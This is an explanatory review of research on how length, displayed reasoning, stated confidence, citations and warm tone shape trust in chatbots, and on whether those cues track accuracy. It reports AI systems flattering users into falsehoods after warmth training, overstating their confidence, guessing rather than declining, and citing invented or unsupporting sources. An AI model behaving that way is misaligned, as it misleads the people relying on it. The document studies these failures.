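Long explanations, confident wording, visible reasoning and links to sources can make a chatbot look trustworthy, as a friendly tone can. Some experiments on these cues used answers the researchers knew to be right or wrong, while others only asked people for ratings or compared answers that differed in several ways at once.

### Length and explanation

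A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, such as 46% to option C on a multiple-choice question, so researchers can measure how confident it is in the answer it chooses. Users normally see only the chosen answer and an explanation, which may sound as sure as any other. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 301 American adults read such explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The explanations came from three models that are now several generations old, and most participants lacked the expertise to check the answers.

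People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. The choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Anyone who expected the models to perform as well as usual would have been too optimistic, regardless of the explanations.

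In a second experiment, 179 of the participants read explanations of three lengths, with three levels of expressed certainty. They were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though extra length was no sign that the answer was right, because the model had generated the answer before the explanation.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, also recorded what people did with the answers. They began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 attempts, and participants ended up agreeing with nine of those 13 wrong answers. Participants said that explanations, contradictions and sources affected whether they relied on an answer, so the researchers tested all three in a larger experiment.

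In that experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers. They had help from an invented assistant called Theta, which was right on four of the eight. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
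|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. This is probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers seemed more plausible than the true ones.

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Participants rated how well Theta had justified its answer almost the same in both cases, with averages on a seven-point scale of 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also left them with fewer questions. Among people who saw a wrong answer, 65% wanted to ask something further when it had no explanation, compared with 28% when it had one. Nguyen's account of clarity predicts this, since people who feel they understand something stop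 looking into it.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with a wrong answer 83% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 70% when it wasn't.

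A reader can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, just as Anderson's novice can notice an unanswered objection. But most people who saw one still accepted the wrong answer, and most of the wrong explanations were consistent. The false claim that grapefruit juice will be out of the body by evening doesn't contradict anything else in the reply. Also, only three questions had contradictory explanations, and those questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

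### Displayed reasoning

Many chatbots now work through a problem before they answer and show the user that work, in full or as a summary. Companies present this as transparency, but the steps shown don't always match how the model reached its answer.

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people in the United States ten logic problems like those on the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult an AI on every problem, and it was right on five. One group saw only the AI's answers. Another saw each answer with a short summary of the AI's reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning first and could then press a button to see the answer.

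| | Answer only | Summary of reasoning | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |

Seeing the reasoning raised trust by about a fifth of a point but didn't help people solve more problems or better judge whether their own answers were right. In all three groups, people were only about five or six points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when they were right than when they were wrong.

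The summary group is the fairest comparison for the answer-only group, because both used GPT-5. The full-reasoning group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, which displays everything it writes while reasoning. The two models were equally accurate on these problems, but gpt-oss-20b's writing or the extra button could explain why the full-reasoning group solved fewer of them.

In the full-reasoning group, about a third of participants said they took most of their answers from the AI, including one who "just followed exactly what it suggested". About a fifth worked out their own answer and compared it with the AI's reasoning. A tenth found the reasoning a burden, and one of them asked the chatbot to "dumb it down". Participants who said they planned and monitored their own thinking more carefully when using AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did.

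### Apparent certainty and stated confidence

Users may think an AI system is more confident than its behavior suggests. In seven preregistered experiments, Colombatto and Fleming, in *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems*, asked people to judge how confident humans and AI systems were as they made decisions. Participants thought the AI was more confident than the human even when both behaved identically. This happened with visual and general knowledge tasks, but the gap was smaller when the task was to recognize emotions. The gap also depended on what participants already believed about the abilities of humans and AI.

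Participants also judged an AI's confidence by its behavior, such as how long it took to answer. A pause is a less dependable sign of doubt in a chatbot than in a person, because a chatbot can pause when its servers are busy. These experiments measured how confident people thought an AI was, not whether they believed it. The two may be connected, since people often assume a confident adviser knows more, as Price and Stone found with imaginary financial advisers.

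A system can also state its confidence as a number. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people logic puzzles, along with an AI's recommendations and a confidence score for each recommendation. Well-calibrated scores improved the accuracy of people's decisions by 20%, while badly calibrated ones improved it by only about 2%, a gain that could have been due to chance. People tended to accept wrong recommendations when the scores were high. Badly calibrated low scores also led them to reject correct recommendations. Participants found the AI more useful when its confidence was high, so a model trained on such ratings could learn to overstate its confidence.

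An example with invented numbers shows why calibration matters. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no puzzles and gets 70 right. It marks 50 answers "90% sure" and 50 answers "50% sure". A user accepts the "90% sure" answers and works out the other 50 puzzles alone, getting 30 right. If the scores are calibrated, 45 of the accepted answers are right, for a total of 75. If the AI assigns the scores at random, only 35 of the accepted answers are right, and the total falls to 65. The user would then have done better to ignore the scores and accept all 100 answers.

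### Citations

Links were the only addition in Kim's experiment that made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. The links were unusually good, though. The researchers took them from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found that all were real and relevant and that they tended to be accurate. Other researchers have found that chatbots sometimes give links that don't support their claims, and those links might not help in the same way.

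Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong but provided links, people who opened one gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links also raised people's average confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, even though they agreed with Theta less often. Some had presumably found the right answer in the links and had good reason to be more confident. But about two-thirds still agreed with Theta's wrong answer, so confidence ratings alone would have been a poor measure of how well the links worked.

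Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, tested whether a citation raises trust when it has nothing to do with the answer. They invited 303 people to ask ten questions each, on any subject, and to rate their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five after each answer. For some of those who saw citations, the researchers cited web pages they found by searching for the text of the answer. For the rest, they cited random pages from the searches for other people's questions.

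People trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. All the citations were decorative in Reynolds's sense, because the researchers looked for even the relevant ones only after ChatGPT had written the answers. The researchers didn't compare trust in right and wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether citations led people to trust wrong answers in particular.

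Participants checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (about 10%). Holding the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address, counted as checking, even if the participant didn't open the page. People who checked tended to trust the answer less. Seeing an irrelevant address could have lowered their trust, but people who already doubted an answer would also have been more likely to check it. When people checked random citations, they rated the answer 7.55 on average, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Irrelevant citations may therefore increase trust mainly when people don't check them.

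Users could also learn about an answer's sources without having to check them. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), participants compared two answers to the same question. One drew on relevant documents the system had retrieved, while the other drew on weaker documents or only on what the model had learned in training. Participants said which they trusted more, then saw the same answers again with accurate notes about their quality, such as a warning that an answer had "no traceable origin". They preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them.

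The increase is large, but the notes came close to giving away which answer was worse. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 60% of the comparisons. In their comments, some participants said they preferred the weaker answer, both before and after seeing the notes, because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Others thought sources mattered for facts but not for questions of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best.

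### How readily people accept wrong answers

Other experiments measured how often people accept mistakes in AI answers. They didn't compare polished answers with rough ones, so they can't show how much of that acceptance is due to polish.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took medical questions from an online forum where doctors reply to patients and had GPT-3, a much older model than those in use in 2026, answer them. Four physicians judged how accurate GPT-3's answers were. Members of the public then rated a mix of the doctors' and GPT-3's answers without knowing who had written them.

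| Source of the answer | Average trust | Average completeness and satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 4.26 | 4.03 |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Doctor | 3.85 | 3.55 |

People trusted the inaccurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers, and the small difference in the table could be due to chance. They also said they were quite likely to follow the advice in inaccurate answers, some of which was potentially harmful, but nobody observed whether they would. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, points out that doctors usually answer on the forum as volunteers, so their replies may have been less thorough than they could have been. The AI's answers could have seemed more trustworthy because they were fuller, because they sounded more assured, or for some other reason.

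A polished answer can also mislead by leaving something out. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. Some received a plan written by GPT-4, from which the researchers had removed an important step. In an experiment with 300 people, those randomly assigned to receive the advice became more confident in both the AI and their own planning. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to overlook what was missing. A novice has little chance of noticing such a gap, since every sentence in the answer may be true. For example, a well-written list of foods that interact with simvastatin could be accurate but omit grapefruit.

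AI advice may also lead people to answer questions they would otherwise have left unanswered. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about small details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and participants could always say they didn't know. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, and the model they used got them wrong almost every time.

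In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask it. The effect was just as strong in a later experiment where the AI's answer appeared automatically. Across the three experiments that scored answers, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered correctly 27.5% of the time, compared with 9.2% for people with AI. As well as filling gaps in what people knew, the AI had therefore led some of them away from answers they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI.

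The researchers suggest that a fluent answer may lower people's standard for deciding that they know enough. The experiments don't establish this, because they compared having an AI with having none, not fluent answers with clumsy ones. A simpler explanation is that people expected the AI to be right. When no money was at stake, they had little reason not to answer. In other conditions, they gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile if they thought the AI was more likely right than wrong. That expectation would be reasonable for many questions, but it was badly mistaken for these.

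In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

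In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong, counting puzzles on which they didn't consult it. They were also more confident overall, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for people without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They attribute it partly to the chatbot's fluent, confident manner, but they didn't vary that manner either. They accept that deferring to a more capable system can be sensible. But people could have checked the answers to these puzzles, since anyone who adds 10 cents to $1.10 can see that the total is too high.

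In a later experiment with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The table shows how often people followed the chatbot's advice after consulting it. The last column gives the share of accepted advice that would be correct if the chatbot were right half the time.

| Group | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Accepted advice that would be right |
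|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 93% | 80% | 54% |
| Later experiment, no reward or feedback | 88% | 80% | 52% |
| Later experiment, reward and feedback | 92% | 58% | 62% |

Without rewards and feedback, people's judgment added very little accuracy. Someone who accepted every piece of advice would have been right 50% of the time, and participants' choices raised that to only 52% or 54%. If the chatbot had been right 95% of the time, the choices people made in the first experiment would have raised that to only about 96%. Rewards and feedback together made people much better at rejecting wrong advice without making them reject more of the right advice. The experiment can't show how much each contributed, but feedback also changed which cues people relied on in the earlier experiments with colored statements. Money alone had a smaller effect in Marcoccia's experiments, where people with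 access to AI were right 14% to 17% of the time when they stood to gain or lose money by their answers, compared with 7% to 11% when nothing was at stake.

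## Tests on models: do tone, length and stated confidence go with accuracy?

To find out whether warm, long or confident answers deserve trust, researchers can give models questions with known answers and measure how often each kind of response is right.

### Training models to be warmer

Developers can make a model warmer by training it on warmer replies. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how this affects accuracy in GPT-4o and four open models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and Llama-70b). Their paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, appeared in *Nature* in April.

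The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite every reply with more empathy, informality and validation, and told it to keep the meaning and facts. They then trained each of the five models on the rewritten replies. To check that the training had made the models warmer, they measured how much better the new answers fitted after phrases like "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new versions warmer.

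Each model answered four sets of questions before and after the training. The researchers took the medical questions from an exam and reworded them as a worried relative might ask them.

| Questions | Rise in error rate after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical exam | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

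After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated that warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points. This was a large increase, since the original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. In an example from a summary with the same title by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), most models call the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack a hoax, but a warm one might reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

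The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the researchers added a sentence in which the user expressed sadness. It shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger and happiness made no clear difference.

The researchers also had users state a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both versions made more errors on these prompts, but the warm models' error rate was now 11 points higher than the originals'. When one user said they were feeling down and thought the Earth was flat, the warm model replied, "You're right, the Earth is flat!" The gap was 12.1 points when users expressed both an emotion and a false belief, compared with 6.8 points in the same analysis when they expressed neither. Because warm models made more errors even when users stated no false belief, sycophancy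 explains only part of the problem.

The paper's abstract gives a rise in error rates of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the main text doesn't show how this range was derived. On plain questions, the average rise was below ten points for all four tasks. The averages exceed ten only when users express sadness or a false belief. The range probably describes particular models on particular tasks under those conditions, so 7.43 points is the better estimate for an ordinary question.

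Standard tests would have missed most of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a broad multiple-choice exam and on school mathematics problems, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the exam. A company that used only such tests to check a new personality could sincerely say that the model's capabilities hadn't changed.

### Was warmth the cause?

Further training can damage a model, whatever tone it teaches. To test for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the five models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

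This rules out the idea that training on these conversations in any style would cause the damage. It doesn't prove that warmth was responsible, because the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways, as the researchers acknowledge. Cold training could also have made the models better at giving direct answers, which would mask some harm caused by the training itself.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the study needed a neutral comparison with models trained on ChatGPT's original replies. They ran this comparison on three small models, using 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. They also trained the models on 4,803 other examples with warm replies, mostly to questions similar to those in the tests. The table shows the average share of questions the three models answered correctly.

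| Questions | Before training | Original ChatGPT replies | Warm versions of those replies | Warm replies to test-like questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% | 76% |
| Trivia | 56% | 49% | 50% | 55% |
| Medical exam | 64% | 59% | 59% | 64% |

Training on the original replies did about as much harm as training on the warm ones, and training on warm replies to more suitable questions did almost none. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause was the mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions, rather than warmth.

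Their own results don't fully support this. They also tested whether models contradict what they otherwise treat as true when a prompt pressures them. On average, the models passed this honesty test 50% of the time before training and 35% after being trained to give warm replies to test-like questions. Another version passed 52% of the time. It was trained to match its tone to the task, for example by being direct about mathematics, firm about false beliefs and warm only when someone needed emotional support.

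The training that preserved accuracy did little to make the models warmer, at least when they answered counseling questions. Their average empathy score on those answers was 3.66 before training. It rose to 4.26 after training on warm versions of ordinary conversations, but was about 3.6 after training on test-like questions, whether the replies were all warm or matched to the task. Warm training did better on the paper's other measures of empathy. In a small trial of reinforcement learning, Shi and colleagues rewarded a model directly for empathy, and it became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts. These experiments therefore don't show how to make a model much warmer without making it less accurate.

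Ibrahim and colleagues trained no models on the original replies, and Shi and colleagues trained none on cold ones, so neither team ran both comparisons. Shi's models were also smaller than most of Ibrahim's and were trained on nearly ten times as many conversations, which could have reduced their accuracy more.

Some experiments avoid this dispute by instructing models to be warm instead of training them, so unsuitable training data can't explain the results. When Ibrahim and colleagues did this with three models, accuracy often fell, though the drops were smaller and less consistent than after training. When Shi and colleagues gave a similar instruction to GPT-4o-mini, the share of trivia questions it answered correctly fell from 73% to 62%. The same instruction raised Llama's score on mathematics problems from 39% to 65% but halved its score on a medical reasoning test. Shi and colleagues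 suspect that the long, detailed prompt helped Llama reason through the mathematics.

These experiments used models that are well behind the best of late 2026, but newer models show a related tension. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were often sycophantic and rarely cold. Telling them to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but seven also failed more often to validate users when they should have.

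### What a warm tone tells the user

In Ibrahim's experiment, a warm tone was evidence against an answer being right (a likelihood ratio below 1) for anyone who saw answers from both versions of a model. Suppose the original model is wrong 20% of the time and its warm version 27.4%, an increase equal to the experiment's average. A reader who receives equal numbers of answers from the two should be about 76% sure that an answer is right before noticing its tone. Warm answers make up 48% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.82, so a warm tone should lower the reader's confidence to about 73%.

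The experiment compared each model with a warmer version of itself, so it doesn't show that warm models are less accurate than other models in general. Users choose between different models that vary in many other ways. A company might give its most capable model the friendliest manner, and that model could easily be more accurate than a curt, weaker rival. Warmth might even go with accuracy across all the chatbots on the market.

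The experiment also didn't compare the warmer and cooler answers of a single model. Nearly all of a warm chatbot's answers are friendly, so a user who always talks to the same one can't learn much from its tone about which answers are wrong. If the user knew that warmth training had made this version less reliable, they would have reason to trust all its answers slightly less.

### Length

Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the warm models wrote shorter answers than the original models, averaging 734 characters compared with 877. The difference in length didn't explain the loss of accuracy, because warmth training still raised the error rate by 6.99 points after the researchers adjusted for length.

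Longer answers were slightly more accurate. The error rate was 0.32 percentage points lower for each extra 100 characters, so answers 500 characters longer (roughly another paragraph) would be wrong about 1.6 points less often. A reader who was 75% sure of the shorter answer should be less than 77% sure of the longer one.

Longer explanations did not go with more accurate answers in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, where the model chose its answer before writing the explanation. In Ibrahim's experiment, length was left to the models, and they may have written slightly more when they had more relevant information. Those models could write no more than a couple of hundred words, and none is current, so the result is a poor guide to the much longer answers people can get in 2026.

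### What "90% sure" is worth

Stated confidence is easier to test than tone because researchers can compare it with how often the answers are right. If a chatbot marks 100 answers "90% sure" and 70 of them are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Researchers often use the Brier score to grade stated confidence. They count a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, subtract this from the stated confidence, square the difference, and take the average. Lower scores are better. In the example, each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one contributes 0.9² = 0.81:

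(70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) ÷ 100 = 0.25

If the chatbot had said "70% sure" every time, it would have scored 0.21 and been perfectly calibrated, but a reader still couldn't tell which 30 answers were wrong. To help the reader tell, a chatbot has to state higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones, which it can do even if its figures are all too high.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose unsolved geometry problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving, and to estimate its chances on each one. After they removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained. The model's average estimate was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved only nine.

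The estimates were still informative. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with five of the other 70. High estimates were therefore about 2.7 times as common for problems it went on to solve as for those it didn't. This ratio is very uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of which relied on related methods. The model was also predicting whether it would succeed, which differs from judging an answer it has already given.

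Confidence in finished answers varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some about details that only an eyewitness could know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guesses among four options and always says "25% sure" can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and most of its confidence figures were either close to 25% or above 80%.

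Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had calibration scores of 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question did about as well, at 0.105. ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated, but its score matched the leader's to three decimal places. Calibration doesn't always follow ability, though. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that Gemini 3 was the second-best model on a reasoning task, yet its stated confidence was off by an average of 27 points. GPT-5.2 was off by 12 points overall, but by less than one point when it was nearly certain.

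Newer models can still be badly overconfident. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked leading models from six companies 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each, and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives results for two of the models when the relevant documents were mixed with irrelevant ones.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
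|---|---|---|
| Answers with confidence of 90 or more | 118 of 123 | 81 of 118 |
| Share of those that were right | 81% | 89% |
| Share of the other answers that were right | 20% (1 of 5) | 62% (23 of 37) |

GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90% or more for almost all its answers, including 22 of the 26 it got wrong. It was only about 1.2 times as likely to state that much confidence when it was right as when it was wrong, compared with about 1.9 times for Fable 5. Users therefore can't assume that "95% sure" means the same thing from one model as from another.

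Across all six models, 72% of the answers graded wrong had a stated confidence of 80 or more. The grading program inflated this share by rejecting some right answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". Sánchez's provisional regrading lowered the share to about 50%, and would probably also make GPT-5.6 Sol look somewhat less overconfident.

Low confidence seems to be a more useful signal than high confidence, though models express it less often. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence figure below 90 only five times, and four of those answers were wrong. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel describes a 2025 study of four chatbots. The psychologist Trent Cash concludes from it that users shouldn't trust an answer when the chatbot expresses low confidence. But chatbots may overestimate their performance even after doing terribly. In a game like Pictionary,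 Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches and got fewer than one right on average. Afterwards, it estimated that it had identified about 14.

All these researchers asked for numerical confidence ratings, which chatbots rarely give unprompted. Ordinary hedges such as "probably" and "I think" might just be polite or habitual wording, so they may not track accuracy even if a model's numbers do.

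### Guessing and declining

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the independent benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of declining or giving a partial answer, on the questions it fails to answer correctly. The company calls this the hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" is a clearer name. Lucky guesses count as correct answers, so they don't affect the rate directly.

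In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. The Google and OpenAI figures aren't strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from the test in October.

The difference affects how much a user can infer from getting an answer at all. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and, for each of the other 400, either decline or give a wrong answer. The model with a guessing rate of 4% gives 16 wrong answers, so 97% of its answers are right. The model with a rate of 51% gives 204 wrong answers, so about 75% of its answers are right.

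Developers have often had little incentive to prevent guessing. Kalai and colleagues traced the problem to tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance, and Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that such scoring encourages models, and the companies that train them, to attempt every question. Training that rewards correct answers without penalizing wrong ones has the same effect. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, a guess with a 30% chance of being right would lose 0.4 points on average, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more likely right than wrong.

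A company can make its model guess less often without making it less accurate. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

A model that often guesses can still be quite reliable if it answers enough questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had the highest net score, 67, which is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. That implies it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, so it guessed on more than half of those it didn't get right. Even so, about 87% of its definite answers were right. A model can also have a low guessing rate despite answering few questions correctly, if it declines nearly all the rest. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of only 8%.

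## Tests on models: do sources, agreement and track records go with accuracy?

Besides noting how sure a chatbot sounds, users can open its links, ask again, ask another chatbot or look up how the model did on tests. All of these take more effort than noticing a friendly tone, and some give less information than people might expect.

### Whether the link exists

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested 53,090 web addresses that ten AI systems had cited. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses didn't open. Between 3% and 13% also had no record in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, so they had probably never existed. Longer lists of sources weren't more reliable. In a second test, GPT-5.1 gave about four times as many links per question as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its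 links failed to open twice as often.

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, found fewer invented links, about 1% to 2%. They examined chats donated by 613 people and also put 1,000 of the prompts to newer models. Their stricter definition, which excluded links that failed because of a server error or a timeout, may explain part of the difference.

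Automated audits can be wrong too. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that the sources for 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be found. After a reader asked about the figures, a re-examination traced them to errors in the checking process.

Developers can largely prevent broken links, though a working link can still lead to the wrong page. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, fewer than 1% of the links in the models' final answers were confirmed as broken.

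### Whether the source supports the answer

Real sources that don't support the claim are a more common problem than invented ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations of numbered legal provisions by 15 models. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real provision that didn't support the claim, and only 1.6% pointed to one that didn't exist. Confirming that a cited provision exists therefore raises the chance that it supports the claim only from about 53% to 54%. The choice of model matters far more, since 90% of GPT-5.4's citations were correct, compared with 23% of Nemotron 49B's.

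Biomedical citations show a similar pattern. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), an AI judge rated 41% of DeepSeek-V4's real citations as fully supporting the claim, 46% as partly supporting it and 13% as not supporting it. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support elsewhere in the papers.

Claims seem to be more accurate when a source supports them. Amani and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the factual accuracy of claims from 1 to 5. ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 when the link beside them supported them and 2.84 when nothing the search had found supported them. For Grok, the averages were 4.40 and 3.40. But the link beside a claim supported it less than half the time, so the presence of a link is a much weaker sign of accuracy than a source that supports the claim.

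### What opening a link tells a novice

A novice who opens a link can sometimes catch an error at once. If the friendly reply about grapefruit juice had linked to the American Academy of Family Physicians' guidance, a user who opened the link would have read that the interaction can last up to three days, which contradicts the reply's advice to wait a few hours. The statement is easy to understand, and the academy's name gives the user a reason to believe it.

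Other sources are harder to apply. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) discusses a US court rule that gives people 30 days to appeal in a civil case. A chatbot could cite this rule correctly and still give bad advice, because a different provision sets the deadline when the federal government is a party. A novice who checked the rule would find "30 days" there and might not realize that an exception applied.

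An exact quotation doesn't show that a model has understood its source. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave AI tools 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Every quotation from the tools running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 appeared word for word in the article cited. But of the 84 articles that mentioned the plume only in passing, the tools classified 79% as discussing it in depth when running GPT-5.6 Sol and 40% when running Claude Opus 5.

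One AI-written summary in the same study described the plume as a warm, moist layer. The original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer, but several of the articles contain the same mistake, so a novice who checked them would have found the error confirmed.

A novice who opens a source can therefore see whether certain words are there, but can't always tell whether they apply or are true. For this reason, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt argue in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) that citations alone don't give users adequate access to the basis of an answer. Asking a chatbot to do the checking may not help. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models with web search judged the validity of 100 references, half of which were valid. The models were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing.

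### Asking the same model again

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Someone who saw DeepSeek-V3 give three different dates for Kalai's birthday could tell that at least two were wrong, even without knowing the right one.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot 100 questions, five times each in separate chats, and takes its most common answer to each. The table shows invented results.

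| | Same answer every time | Answers vary |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer is right | 63 | 7 |
| Most common answer is wrong | 10 | 20 |

The chatbot is right on 70 of 100 questions. When it gives the same answer every time, it is right on 86% of questions (63 of 73). When its answers vary, the most common one is right on only 26% (7 of 27), so variation is a strong sign of error.

The other ten errors are stable, meaning the model repeats them however often the user asks. The advice to leave a few hours between grapefruit juice and a tablet could easily be one of them, if the model has learned such spacing as a general rule.

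Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for such errors by sampling 15 extra answers to each question. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many stable errors as smaller ones. If a better version of the chatbot in the example made only five varying errors but still ten stable ones, asking again would expose a third of its errors instead of two-thirds.

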